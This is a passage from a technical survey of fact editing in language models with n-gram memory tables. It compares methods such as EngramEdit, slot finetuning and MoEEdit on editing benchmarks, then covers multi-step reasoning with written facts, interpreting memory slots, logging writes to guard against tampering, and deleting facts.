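| Expert finetuning | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 | 76.7 | 76.8 | 43.1 |
| UnKE | 84.5 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 49.9 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 | 85.1 | 78.7 | 44.4 |
| Slot finetuning | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 | 66.9 | 56.5 | 36.9 |
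| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 | 97.3 | 93.7 | 38.3 |

On CounterFact, MoEEdit, slot finetuning and EngramEdit almost all succeed on the prompt used for each edit. MoEEdit's edits work on only two thirds of the paraphrases and lower specificity by 23 points. Slot finetuning preserves specificity but works on even fewer paraphrases, which would be expected if it changes only the slots for one wording. EngramEdit does well on all three measures.

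The comparison partly reflects EngramEdit's extra training text, because the other methods used only the original prompt. When Cai and colleagues gave slot finetuning the same four paraphrases, its generalization on CounterFact rose from 59.1% to 90.7%, so most of EngramEdit's lead over that method came from the paraphrases. MoEEdit did worse when given the paraphrases, reaching 80.7% efficacy and 59.8% generalization.

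On ZsRE, the paraphrases raised slot finetuning's generalization only to 64.2%, so EngramEdit's way of computing the changes seems to matter more there. Slot finetuning failed on about a third of the ZsRE edit prompts themselves. This is likely in part because the scoring is stricter and requires the new answer to be the model's top prediction, not just more probable than the old one.

EngramEdit's specificity on ZsRE is lower than that of the methods that edit experts, and lower than before editing. Cai and colleagues point out that this score also rewards a method for correcting wrong answers to unrelated questions. They therefore counted the correct answers that became wrong and the wrong answers that became correct, as percentages of all unrelated questions:

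| | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct |
|---|---|---|
| UnKE | 2.95 | 11.26 |
| MoEEdit | 2.30 | 5.14 |
| Slot finetuning | 5.06 | 0.40 |
| EngramEdit | 5.25 | 0.92 |

New correct answers explain much, but not all, of the gap. EngramEdit also lost roughly one in eight of the answers the model originally got right, about twice as many as MoEEdit. Slot finetuning lost almost as many as EngramEdit, so the cause is probably the use of these slots and not the least-squares step. The gains from editing experts may come from the model learning the benchmark's answer format, which would help on all its questions.

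### Longer runs and shared slots

In a longer run of 5,000 CounterFact edits, the model failed on 49 edit prompts. It failed on 48 (about 11%) of the 433 facts that shared an n-gram with another edited fact, and on one of the other 4,567. This is the conflict from the worked example, in which different facts need different changes to the same slot.

The model also kept over 96% of its average F1 score on six general tasks after the 5,000 edits. The largest loss was on MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. Cai and colleagues suggest that edits may change the internal states for only one of the two sentences, because the model reads different slots for different wordings. Each task had only 100 test questions, so small changes in the individual scores mean little.

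### Which parts of the method matter

The paraphrases make the largest difference to generalization on CounterFact. EngramEdit scores 75.0% without them, 95.2% with two, 97.0% with four and 97.2% with eight. With four, about 98% of the test paraphrases contain an n-gram that the method changed for that fact. The other 2% account for half of the failures on paraphrases, which supports the idea that the main obstacle is reaching the right slots.

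Solving for all phrasings together also matters. When Cai and colleagues solved for each phrasing separately, generalization on CounterFact fell to 72.8% and efficacy on ZsRE fell from 97.3% to 57.4%. The worked example may explain these drops. Solving for one phrasing alone moves the shared slot and that phrasing's private slot by 0.476 each. If both phrasings' changes to the shared slot are then added, each phrasing receives 1.43 instead of 1.

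The length of the n-grams involves a trade-off between generalization and specificity:

| N-grams edited | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 98.3% | 96.4% | 84.5% |
| 3 tokens | 90.3% | 83.2% | 86.6% |
| 4 tokens | 68.9% | 57.8% | 87.4% |
| 2, 3 and 4 tokens | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |
| 1 to 4 tokens | 99.0% | 96.0% | 74.6% |

Most of the edit's effect comes from the 2-grams, probably because many lie within the subject's name. Five phrasings with three n-grams each could involve 15 different n-grams per fact, but the average was fewer than five, so the phrasings must have shared most of them. Editing single tokens reduces specificity by over ten points, since a single token from a name can appear in many other texts, and it doesn't improve the other scores.

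The penalty on common n-grams makes little difference. Without it, efficacy falls from 99.5% to 98.8% and specificity from 85.2% to 84.7%, though the drop in specificity is within the margin of error. CounterFact may be a weak test of this part of the method because its unrelated prompts concern other subjects. Of the unrelated prompts that the model answered correctly before editing, about nine in ten contain none of the changed n-grams, so the penalty cannot help them directly.

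### Editing a gated memory

LongCat-Flash-Lite has no gate, so the effects of several slot changes add together. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has one, and Wu notes that the retrieved value grows in proportion to the slot contents, while the gate responds only to their direction. Doubling a slot change therefore doesn't simply double its effect.

To handle this, Cai and colleagues propose either finding the slot changes by gradient descent or approximating the gate as linear near its current setting. They give equations for both approaches but test neither, so their results don't yet show how well EngramEdit works on a gated model.

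ENGRAFT (2026) edits the gated table of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. According to Wu, it optimises the table rows by gradient descent and stores the result as a removable overlay. Its KL constraint limits changes in a probability distribution, whereas EngramEdit's penalty mainly limits the size of the slot changes.

### Writing one person's facts

Li also writes to gated memories, but adds new facts about a user instead of correcting old ones. His models use 2-grams and 3-grams to select memory rows, so the end of a phrase such as "My favorite spice is" determines which roughly 16 rows the model reads before it answers.

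Li fills these rows in one of three ways. The fastest takes less than a millisecond and uses a single step to compute contents that push the next prediction towards the answer. The second refines these contents with a few gradient steps and takes about a second per fact. The third optimises all of a user's facts together to limit interference, and Li recommends it for more than about 30 facts.

In a test with 16 facts, the gate's value at the end of the phrase rose from 0.02 to 0.99 after the second kind of write, so the new contents both open the gate and supply the answer. The model's internal state stayed exactly the same at every other position in the test sentences.

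Li's writes work only if the lookup comes late enough in the network. When Li wrote to the early lookup at layer 2 instead of the later one, recall fell from 100% to about 25%. EngramEdit succeeds even with a memory at the very bottom of the network, possibly because it writes at the subject and optimises the change through all the layers above, while Li's rows push directly towards the next token.

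To measure side effects, Li wrote facts about 20 users into a model with 1.22 billion parameters, either as slots or as a LoRA for each user. He then measured bits per byte, where lower values mean better prediction, on 262,000 tokens of unrelated text. On average, the LoRA raised this value by 1.784, more than tripling it, and the slots raised it by 0.00005. Averaged over three training runs, the LoRA's increase was about 33,000 times as large.

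The result for slots should hold generally, because unrelated text rarely contains the user's phrases. The ratio is less informative, because it depends on how heavily Li trained the LoRA. He used rank 64 and 1,500 steps per fact, which did far more damage than most developers would accept. Lighter training would probably do less damage.

Tests on random text also reveal little about how the model handles sentences that resemble the stored fact. If each word is one token, "My sister's favorite spice is" ends in the same three tokens as "My favorite spice is" and leads to the same 16 rows. Only the gate could then stop the model from giving the user's favourite spice as the sister's. Gao and colleagues found errors of this kind with invented subjects, as described earlier.

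### What editing benchmarks miss

The scoring method can change which editor looks best. On CounterFact with GPT-J-6B, Singh had the edited model write its answer for 147 facts and found that AlphaEdit beat ROME, 89% to 84%. In a run with 2,000 facts, where one score combined efficacy, generalization and specificity, ROME led 0.80 to 0.46. Another method, WISE, passed the software's own check on 141 of the 147 edits, but the model wrote the correct answer for only two thirds of the facts.

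Researchers can also test the unedited model without noticing. With one setting, the editing library EasyEdit restores the original weights before it returns the model.

Li also found that slots beat retrieval on LOCOMO, a test of memory for long conversations, when he scored word overlap on questions that needed a single fact. When another language model judged the answers, retrieval won by 5 to 10 points. Li had trained the model on only the first token of each answer, so it often began correctly and then continued with something wrong. Training on whole answers put slots ahead again in the larger models.

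Singh's main criticism is about questions that an edit should not apply to. He built INLAY, which leaves the model unchanged and stores edits in a separate table. For each question, INLAY can repeat a stored answer, reason from retrieved evidence, or ignore the edits and let the model answer normally. Choosing correctly among these options should be an important part of such a method.

Singh tried every available action on 1,689 questions from three benchmarks, each in three formats. Choosing the best action for each question got 78.74% right, and so did a fixed rule that repeats the stored answer where possible and otherwise reasons from the evidence. Ignoring the edits was never the only correct choice, because every question asked for an edited answer. A method that applied its edits to everything would therefore lose no accuracy on these questions.

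To check this explanation, Singh removed the relevant edit from the table for half of the questions. Choosing the best action then scored 4.2 points higher than the fixed rule, and ignoring the edits was the only correct choice for 52 questions. The cases are artificial, so they don't show how often the problem would arise in normal use.

His conclusion is somewhat too broad, since CounterFact includes prompts about other subjects, which the 1,689 questions leave out. But CounterFact and ZsRE don't systematically test other facts about the edited subject. Results are much worse on RippleEdits, which does. On Qwen2.5-7B, ROME scored 95% for specificity on CounterFact but 11% for preserving other facts about the same subject, compared with 37% for the unedited model. On the same measure, INLAY scored 17% and retrieval 41%.

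These missing tests matter especially for EngramEdit because it changes the slots for the n-grams in the subject's name. After an edit to Darrieux's mother tongue, the model can also read the changed slots when it is asked about her birthplace or her films. The penalty for changing how the model continues "Danielle Darrieux is a" may protect some of these facts, but the specificity scores on CounterFact and ZsRE do not measure how many.

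## Whether the model can reason with written facts

Suppose a developer writes two new facts into a model: A's doctor is B, and B works at C. The model may then correctly name A's doctor and B's workplace but fail when someone asks where A should go for a check-up. The usual editing scores miss this failure to combine facts, because each test question asks for a single stored answer.

Answering the question about A takes two steps, and the question does not mention B, who links the facts. A model can answer directly, doing both steps inside the network, or it can first write out that A's doctor is B and continue from there. This choice makes a large difference for written facts.

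### How to score a two-step question

Suppose the model recalls the first fact with probability $p_1$ and the second with probability $p_2$. If the two are independent, it recalls both with probability $p_1 p_2$. With probabilities of 80% and 50%, a model that always combined the facts it recalled would answer 40% of the two-step questions.

Some correct answers will be guesses. After learning fifty workplaces, a model may name one of them whenever a question mentions work. To estimate how often this happens, researchers ask mismatched questions, which pair a subject with a relation that doesn't belong to it, and measure how often the model still gives an answer from the written facts. They subtract this rate from the two-step score.

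Tests that use facts from pretraining need a further precaution. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. Otherwise, a model could link "Scarlett Johansson" to "United States" without working out either of the steps between them. Questions about invented entities avoid this problem.

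### Fifty written chains

Gao and colleagues wrote 50 chains of two facts about invented entities into the n-gram memory of a model with 124 million parameters. They did this with three random seeds and counted an answer as correct if its token was the model's top prediction.

| Seed | First step | Second step | Two steps | Product of the single steps | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 27 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 14.0 | 6 of 50 |
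| 777 | 22 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 13 of 50 | 12.3 | 10 of 50 |
| 1234 | 22 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 11.9 | 6 of 50 |
| Average | 47% | 54% | 26% | 25% | 15% |

A model that chained written facts perfectly would score the product on the two-step questions, while one that never chained them would score about 15%, as on the mismatched questions. The two-step score is no higher than the product, but this doesn't support their conclusion that the model cannot combine written facts.

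The observed 26% is 11 points above that 15% baseline. If 25% is the right target, the model combined fewer than half of the pairs it could recall. However, guesses may have raised the single-step scores too. Subtracting 15 points from each leaves 32% and 39%, whose product is about 13%. With that target, 11% would be close to perfect chaining. The totals don't show which target is right. A better analysis would take only the chains where the model answered both single-step questions correctly and count how many of their two-step questions it also answered correctly.

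A control experiment with seed 777 has the same problem. The model answered 27 of 50 questions correctly when the prompt supplied the intermediate entity B, and 13 when it did not. Gao and colleagues infer that the model can use B when it sees it but does not retrieve it for reasoning. However, failures to recall the first fact could explain the whole gap. With B in the prompt, the model needs only the second step, which it got right in 28 of 50 cases when asked about it alone. Without B, it must also recall the first fact, which it did in 22 of 50 cases. Multiplying 27 by 22/50 gives about 12 expected correct answers without B, close to the actual 13.

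The researchers also varied the number of chains, using one seed:

| Chains written | Two steps | Product | Mismatched | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 1.9 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| 25 | 3 | 2.4 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| 50 | 15 | 5.4 | 6 | 16 | 17 |
| 100 | 12 | 13.5 | 8 | 26 | 26 |

This table contradicts Gao and colleagues' claim that two-step success never exceeds the product. With 50 chains, the model got 15 hits against 5.4 expected, and 9 remain after subtracting the 6 from mismatches. They treat the excess as a fluctuation, which is plausible if the expected number includes guesses, since 5.4 and 6 add up to 11.4. But by that standard the three-seed test should have produced about 20 hits, and it produced 13. Neither way of calculating the expected number fits both tables.

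Recall of the two facts may also not be independent. If training stored some chains well and others badly, both facts could have been available for the same 15 or 16 chains. The product is particularly doubtful in the first row, because it assumes 50 chains were written when only 12 were. If all the single-step hits came from those 12, the expected number would be 8.

The released model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was no better as a test. The researchers wrote six two-fact chains into its table, and the model produced the right first token for all twelve facts. In longer answers, however, it recovered the intermediate entity in only three chains and ignored the second fact in all six. Supplying the intermediate entity did not help. Because the model could not state the second fact, the test could not show whether it can chain facts.

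### Why direct answers fail

Li stored 63 pairs of facts, such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex", in a model with 1.22 billion parameters, then asked questions such as where the doctor works. This test is easier to interpret because the model recalled 99.2% of the single facts, so it would have answered about 98% of the questions correctly if it combined facts perfectly. It answered 90.6% correctly when the question happened to end in the same words as the second stored phrase, but only 12.9% (4 of 31) when it had to connect the facts. Li attributes most of those four correct answers to coincidences of wording.

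The hashed addresses explain this result. "Where does my doctor work?" does not contain "Patel", so the model never reads the rows for phrases with that name. Even if the model infers internally that the doctor is Patel, this cannot change which rows it reads. Rows for common wording such as "works at" may still hold traces of many stored answers, which would explain some correct guesses.

Learned keys remove one obstacle, because a memory layer computes its query from the hidden state. But a model with a single memory layer, like the one Lin and colleagues trained, cannot use the result of one lookup to make another in the same pass. Information only moves up through the layers, so what layer 12 retrieves cannot affect any query at layer 12, even at a later token. For a second lookup, the model would need another memory layer higher up, as in the larger models of Berges and colleagues, or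 it would have to write out the intermediate answer first. *Lngram* (2026) describes an n-gram memory with addresses computed from hidden states, which could in principle retrieve facts about an entity the text does not name.

Better addressing may not be enough, because models without a memory table have the same difficulty. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, finetuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts about who is married to whom and where each spouse was born. The training data also included worked two-step questions about other couples. The models recalled the individual facts, but when they answered new two-step questions directly, they did no better than chance. When they wrote out the steps, they answered most of the questions correctly.

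The researchers then trained the first fact into Llama's lower layers and the second into its upper layers, so that the model could look them up in order. Direct answers still failed. They worked when both facts appeared in the same training document, or when one came from pretraining.

Models are now much better at chaining facts they learned in pretraining. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions without writing out intermediate steps. The difficulty with newly taught facts therefore seems to come at least partly from how models store them, not from a general inability to take two steps.

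### Letting the model write the steps

The benchmark *MQuAKE* (2023) tests whether a model can reason with edited facts. One case changes Fernando Santos's citizenship from Portugal to the United Kingdom, and the United Kingdom's head of state from Elizabeth II to Emmerson Mnangagwa. The edited model should then name Mnangagwa as the head of state of Santos's country of citizenship.

Cai and colleagues applied the edits from 3,000 such cases to LongCat-Flash-Lite and asked it questions that take two, three or four steps to answer. They asked it either to answer directly or to write out its reasoning first. The overall percentages below weight each group by its number of cases.

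| | Direct, all cases | Written steps, all cases | Written, 2 steps | Written, 3 steps | Written, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert finetuning | 5.7 | 8.5 | 12.6 | 3.6 | 9.7 |
| UnKE | 4.7 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 9.6 |
| MoEEdit | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Slot finetuning | 4.8 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| EngramEdit | 6.0 | 25.2 | 36.9 | 20.1 | 15.1 |

EngramEdit did about as well as finetuning an expert layer when the model answered directly. When the model wrote out its steps, EngramEdit got nearly three times as many cases right as the next best method.

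Cai and colleagues suggest that each written step can trigger the lookup of the next fact. The question contains "Fernando Santos", so the model reads the changed slots for his name and can write that he is a citizen of the United Kingdom. With "United Kingdom" now in the text, the model reads the changed slots for that name as it continues. In a direct answer, "United Kingdom" never appears, so the second edit has no effect.

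This account fits how n-gram memories work, and the scores give it some support. If each step succeeded independently 60% of the time, accuracy would be 36%, 22% and 13% for two, three and four steps, which is close to what EngramEdit achieved. The weak result for slot finetuning also fits the account. That method also writes at the subject's name, but its edits worked on far fewer paraphrases, and a model writing its own intermediate sentences will often use new wording.

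There is no direct evidence yet, because the scoring checks only the final answer and counts a case as correct if the model answers any one version of its question correctly. *PokeMQA* (2023) proposes a stricter score that also requires every intermediate answer to be correct. An even better test would switch off the second edit after the model has written the first step. Cai and colleagues switched off edits to show that the model depends on them for single facts, but did not try this on MQuAKE.

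Part of EngramEdit's lead may also come from the other methods damaging the model's writing. MoEEdit scored lower with written steps than without them, which is odd given that it succeeded on 99% of its CounterFact edits. The scoring program looks for a line beginning with "Answer:" within 128 tokens, so a model that writes too much before answering or loses the format gets no credit, even if its reasoning is sound.

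Even so, EngramEdit failed on three quarters of the cases. Some of these failures may come from the benchmark. In a widely used set of 3,000 MQuAKE cases, *DeepEdit* (2024) found 998 whose expected answer became wrong once the edits from other cases were also applied. If the cases in this experiment have similar conflicts, even a perfect editor would be marked wrong on some of them.

### One reasoning adapter for all users

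Li tries to improve direct answers instead. He keeps each user's facts in slots and trains one LoRA, shared by all users, to reason with such facts. Each training example lists the relevant facts, asks an indirect question and gives the answer. An indirect question might ask for someone's age when the known fact is their year of birth. The training examples come from ten people who are not in the test. In the test, the prompt contains only the question, so the model has to get the facts from the slots.

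Over three training runs with 20 test users, the slots and shared adapter together answered 41.2% of indirect questions correctly, compared with 7.3% for a separate LoRA for each user. Both methods recalled nearly all facts on direct questions.

The per-user LoRA is a weak baseline, however. In 49 of 60 cases, it made the model worse at indirect questions than it was before learning anything about the user. In the first run, the untouched model answered about a fifth of these questions without knowing any of the user's facts, since an answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the next 16 tokens. The model answered 23% with slots alone and 44% with slots and the adapter. A twofold gain is therefore a better estimate of the adapter's contribution.

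When Li trained the adapter on personal facts and tested it on medical records, it still outperformed per-user LoRA, 31% to 4%. The advantage shrank to 2.8-fold when he first trained the base model to answer questions in the test's format.

Unlike the slots, the adapter acts on every input, so using it gives up the guarantee that unrelated text stays unaffected. It raised the loss on unrelated text by 0.385 bits per byte, from a starting value of 0.73. This is much less than the 1.70 added by a per-user LoRA, but it is still a large decline in general language ability.

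The adapter also cannot change which rows the model reads for a question. It can help the model use the rows that the question's words retrieve, but it cannot fetch Patel's workplace if the question does not mention Patel. Li still lists chaining two stored facts as an unsolved problem and proposes pretraining on examples in which the model recites a fact before reasoning from it. When he trained the adapter on another model's written reasoning, accuracy fell from 44.5% to 38.5% in one version and to 28.0% in another. He attributes the drop to the test, which scores a short answer and leaves no room for written steps.

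### What a developer can count on

The two-step score of 26%, EngramEdit's 25% and the shared adapter's 41% are not comparable. The two-step score counts correct top predictions by a tiny model, EngramEdit's counts exact final answers from a model with 68.5 billion parameters, and the shared adapter's counts any mention of the answer by a model with 1.22 billion. The shared adapter's test also includes questions that need only one stored fact and some general knowledge.

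The results do agree that a model with an n-gram memory can use a written fact when the text contains the words that lead to that fact's slots, whether those words come from the user or from the model's own reasoning. None of the experiments clearly shows a model chaining two written facts when those words are missing. The experiments also don't cover memory layers with learned keys, where the outcome could be different.

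A developer can therefore let the model write out its steps, or have the surrounding software ask for A's doctor first and then for that doctor's workplace. Gao and colleagues recommend the second approach, but it depends on the model stating each fact in full, which Qwen mostly failed to do in their test.

A developer can also store the combined answer as a separate fact. Li did this for the multi-step part of LOCOMO, the test of memory for long conversations, by storing each question with its answer. His largest model scored 0.30 on word overlap, compared with 0.11 for the best retrieval method. The model doesn't have to chain facts together, but the developer has to foresee the question. The information is also stored twice, so if B moves to another clinic, correcting B's workplace leaves the stored answer about A unchanged.

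## What inspecting the slots can show

A developer inspecting a table of memory slots may want to know which slots an update changed, which slots an answer depends on, or what a slot learned in pretraining means. Comparing copies of the table from before and after the update shows which slots changed. Finding out which slots an answer depends on takes an experiment. Researchers still know very little about what individual pretrained slots mean.

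### Which slots an update changed

A developer can list the changed slots by subtracting the old table from the new one and keeping every row with a nonzero difference. The same subtraction works on any model, but after full finetuning the list would contain nearly every weight. After 2,000 edits with EngramEdit, the list contained 9,253 vectors. Comparing the tables is also more reliable than using the training code's record of selected slots, because AdamW can change slots outside the selection.

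How much a developer can learn from the list of changed slots depends on how the model addresses them. Cai and colleagues store each change under its exact n-gram, so the developer can see that an edit changed "Danielle Darrieux". In an ordinary hashed table, the list contains only row numbers, so the developer has to hash the n-grams of a large corpus to find which ones map to the changed rows. If the model selects slots by learned keys, the developer has to run the model on that corpus instead.

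Even from a readable list, a developer can learn little about the effects of a change. In Wu's experiment, the slots for a colon followed by a line break caused much of the drift on maths problems, which would be hard to guess from the characters themselves. A list of final changes also doesn't show which edit made each change. After 5,000 edits, 285 of the 22,778 changed n-grams belonged to more than one edited fact, and the overlay stored only one combined change for each of those n-grams. To trace these changes to particular edits, a developer needs a log of every write.

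Some changes leave no trace in the stored table. Li built a small multi-user server that copies a user's rows into the table when a request arrives, runs the model and then restores the original rows. An auditor who compared the table before and after the request would find no difference, even if the model had used a false row to answer. A system like this has to record which rows it copied in for each request.

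### Which slots an answer depends on

The slots a model reads for a prompt are easy to list, but the model may not use all of them. For example, the core set that Lin and colleagues counted contains slots that the model reads for a question and all its paraphrases, whether or not it needs them to answer. In an n-gram memory, the gate can suppress almost everything the slots supply.

*Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the two Metis-1.6 language models, describes an extreme case. Both models looked up 16 slots at every position, but after pretraining their average gate values were between 0.0001 and 0.0031. Deleting the larger model's entire 1.77-billion-parameter table left the model's error on ordinary text unchanged to four decimal places. The report gives two likely reasons: the early layers already combined neighbouring tokens, and collisions between frequent and rare phrases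 made the table's contents noisy. Both are guesses, and the models were also trained with a different optimiser from the one intended.

To find out whether an answer depends on a slot, a developer has to change the slot and see whether the answer changes. Cai and colleagues did this with the model that held 2,000 edits. They tested each fact with its edit prompt and two unseen paraphrases, for a total of 6,000 prompts. The model scored the new answer above the old one on 5,850 of them.

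For each fact, they then switched off only the changes made for that fact (4.7 on average) and left the original contents of those slots in place. The new answer now lost on 5,228 of the 5,850 prompts (89%). Switching off all 9,253 changes had almost the same effect. When they instead switched off the same number of randomly chosen changes made for other facts, the new answer lost on none of the prompts.

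The 622 prompts on which the model still favoured the new answer probably do not indicate a second copy of the edits. Before any editing, the model already favoured the new answer on about 11% of such prompts, which would be roughly 640 of the 6,000.

The random comparison is less demanding than it looks, because the model will rarely read any of five slots drawn from more than 9,000 when it processes a prompt about Darrieux. Switching off the changes to those slots could therefore hardly matter. The comparison does show that the effect depends on which changes are missing, not just how many. A harder test would switch off changes that the model does read for that prompt but that belong to another fact.

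Checking for changed slots can also help to explain side effects. After the 2,000 edits, the model failed on 567 unrelated prompts that it had previously answered correctly. Of these, 523 contained at least one changed n-gram. Cai and colleagues' figures imply that the model failed on between a quarter and a third of the unrelated prompts with a changed n-gram, compared with 0.28% of those without one. A developer could therefore flag risky prompts by checking their n-grams against the overlay, without running the model. (The 44 failures without a changed n-gram should have been impossible. Cai and colleagues suggest that rounding differences between runs tipped some very close scores.)

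### Following one fact through the network

In the test with 16 written facts, Li also traced how the writes changed the model's internal state at each layer. The change was exactly zero everywhere except at the trigger, the position where the model reads the rewritten rows. There it began at the lookup layer, and the result was the same for two ways of computing the row contents. A LoRA changes the state everywhere, so the same measurement could not show where a LoRA had stored a fact.

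The exact zeros depend on the test sentence. Li notes that the trigger's last few tokens occur only once in that sentence, so no other position reads the same rows. The trigger presumably also comes at the end of the sentence, because attention in the higher layers would otherwise carry the change to later words.

The trace shows where a write acts much more clearly than what it contains. The change in the internal state pointed in almost the same direction as the row's projected contents, with a cosine similarity of 0.999 (1 means the same direction). An auditor could try to read the answer from those contents by comparing them with the output layer's vector for each token. For the correct answer, the similarity was 0.59 with the fastest kind of write, but only 0.16 to 0.18 with the two kinds that use gradient descent. The gradient methods recall facts better, but their writes are harder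 to read this way.

### Where pretrained knowledge sits

In these tests, the researchers knew which slots to examine because they had just written the facts into them. Researchers usually don't know which slots hold knowledge from pretraining, so most have disabled the whole table instead. When Cheng and colleagues suppressed the output of their Engram table, the model kept 29% to 44% of its performance on factual tests and 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the prompt contains the needed information. Li found the same pattern in much smaller models, though the effect was about ten times weaker.

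Cheng and colleagues conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge. The model still did well on reading comprehension with the table disabled, which supports their conclusion by showing that disabling it did not simply break the model. But the backbone had been trained with the table and was tested without it, as when the tables of the released models were emptied. Some facts might therefore be stored in the backbone but depend on a signal from the table.

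This kind of test can exaggerate how much a model needs the contents of its memory. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) measures image quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. Closing the memory's gate in a trained model raised FID to 115. But a new model trained with a table of fixed random numbers had an FID of 2.53, compared with 2.43 for a learned table, so the model needed the connection to the memory but hardly needed any learned contents.

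A fixed random vector still identifies the pattern that has just appeared, and the backbone can learn the rest. Something similar could happen with facts in a language model, although image quality is a very different measure from factual recall. Training a language model with a fixed random table and then asking it factual questions would help show whether it does.

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) designed a model to store rare facts in its memory. They sorted 3.2 billion documents into 16 clusters by topic, divided each cluster into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this to create four levels. Each cluster has its own block of parameters, which is much larger than a slot. For each document or question, the model adds the blocks for the matching clusters to its feed-forward layers. A block therefore trains only on documents about similar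 topics, while the rest of the model trains on all the documents.

To separate the effect of the contents from the effect of having more parameters, they also trained a generic block of the same total size that serves every input. All models practised with both kinds of memory, so switching to the generic block creates less of a mismatch than disabling a table. The scores below are average accuracies on tests of common knowledge and of specific knowledge:

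| Backbone | Common, generic block | Common, matching blocks | Specific, generic block | Specific, matching blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 47.9% | 48.7% | 35.7% | 40.3% |
| 410 million parameters | 55.5% | 56.1% | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| 1.4 billion parameters | 64.4% | 64.5% | 51.3% | 54.9% |

The matching blocks raised scores on specific knowledge by about four points but hardly affected common knowledge. This is better evidence that the memory holds specific facts, although the gains are modest. The gains were much larger for very rare facts. When asked for the atomic numbers of the elements that appear least often in the training text, the largest model answered 17% correctly without memory and 83% with it. The version with memory had also trained for longer, which may explain part of the increase.

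Pouransari and colleagues then blocked the 410-million-parameter model from using the best-matching sixteenth of its memory. Its accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%, so much of this knowledge was in the blocked part. The remaining correct answers came from the backbone, from other blocks or from guesses. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also kept a large share of its factual accuracy without the table. An auditor who finds no slot for a fact therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't know it.

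### What a single slot means

Even in a model designed this way, the memory's labels are coarse. At the third level, the deepest these three models use, a block covers an average of about 780,000 documents. An auditor can look up the documents used to train a block and see their general topic, but can't tell which facts the block learned from them.

Cheng and colleagues looked at when the gate opens in an n-gram memory. In their examples, it opened at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and set phrases such as "By the way", which fits the intended design. However, their model computes eight gate values for every token, and they displayed the ones that best matched recognisable phrases. They report that some of the others showed no interpretable pattern. An open gate shows that the model is using the retrieved rows, but not what each row contributes.

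A row may not have a single meaning, because unrelated phrases share hashed rows. In the larger Metis-1.6 model, each 2-gram table has one row for every 2,500 possible 2-grams, although most of those 2-grams never occur in text. An auditor would also have to study all eight rows for a phrase together, because changing one might have little effect while the other seven still hold information about the phrase.

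Memory layers avoid accidental hash collisions, so their slots might be easier to interpret. The closest evidence comes from models built from experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tests whether a simple classifier can detect a concept from the activity of a few neurons. One neuron from an expert was often almost enough, whereas the classifier usually needed several from an ordinary feed-forward layer. Across the twelve models tested, neurons were also more specific in models that use fewer experts at once. This trend is encouraging for memory layers, which read a very small share of their slots, but the study did not test them.

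*RouterInterp* presents evidence that a whole expert usually serves several unrelated fine-grained features, and notes that attempts to assign each expert a single broad topic have mostly failed. An expert contains many neurons, and each could respond to a different concept. Both findings suggest that labelling a large unit with one topic will usually be wrong.

PEER and Monet divide a layer into a very large number of tiny experts. PEER finds them with product keys, which makes it closely related to a memory layer. The blog post *a research bet on sae like expert architectures* describes an unproven hope that each tiny expert will have one readable function. A related post, *research log monet peer sparse experts*, reports that adding a small ordinary feed-forward network solved a technical problem but made the model somewhat less interpretable. This happens because the model can then learn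 things in the ordinary network instead of the experts, just as a model with a memory table can store facts in its backbone.

Slots are easier to interpret when the model fills them from a known text. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) describes a model that writes to its memory slots while it reads. In one example, the researchers hid a six-digit number in a text of about 4,000 tokens and later asked for it. Most of the slots the model retrieved contained the correct next token, and the researchers could trace them to the place in the text where the number appeared. Some slots were wrong, but the model combined 16 slots and still gave the right number. The contents of a pretrained slot can't be traced to one place in a text, because they result from many small updates on different documents.

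### Protecting the table

A table that is easy to write to is also easier to tamper with. Singh warns that anyone with access to an editable memory could insert false information. His system, INLAY, adds an edit in 5 to 15 milliseconds without training. Changing a model's weights usually requires training equipment and leaves records, but a memory write can go unnoticed unless the developer logs it. INLAY's memory sits outside the model, but the same concern applies to slots, since Li's fastest writes take less than a millisecond. Singh recommends protecting the memory as strictly as the model's weights. Cai and colleagues also call for restricting editing to authorised users, verifying each new fact, and checking for unintended effects.

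A useful log would record the old and new contents of each changed slot, the source of the new fact, and who approved it. The developer would need to keep the log and a trusted copy of the table where people with permission to edit slots could not alter them. Comparing the live table with the trusted copy would then reveal any permanent change missing from the log. It would not reveal whether an approved change was true, because someone looking at the rows of numbers could not tell a correct employer for Alex from a false one. Someone still has to check the fact before it is written to the table.

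## Deleting a fact

A log that records the old contents of every changed slot also lets a developer undo a write. If someone wrote Alex's employer into the table last week, the developer can copy the old contents back into the same slots to restore the model to its earlier state. Deleting a fact can also mean dropping an entry from a database that the model consults, or trying to remove something the model learned in pretraining. These three tasks differ greatly in difficulty, and each needs its own test of success.

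| Task | Example | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing a recorded write | Taking back last week's edit about Alex | The slots hold exactly what they would hold if nobody had made the write |
| Deleting an entry from a store of facts | Dropping Alex's entry from an external memory | The store keeps no trace of the entry, and the rest of the model does not supply the fact |
| Removing a pretrained fact | Removing an employer that the model learned from web pages | The model behaves like one trained without those pages |

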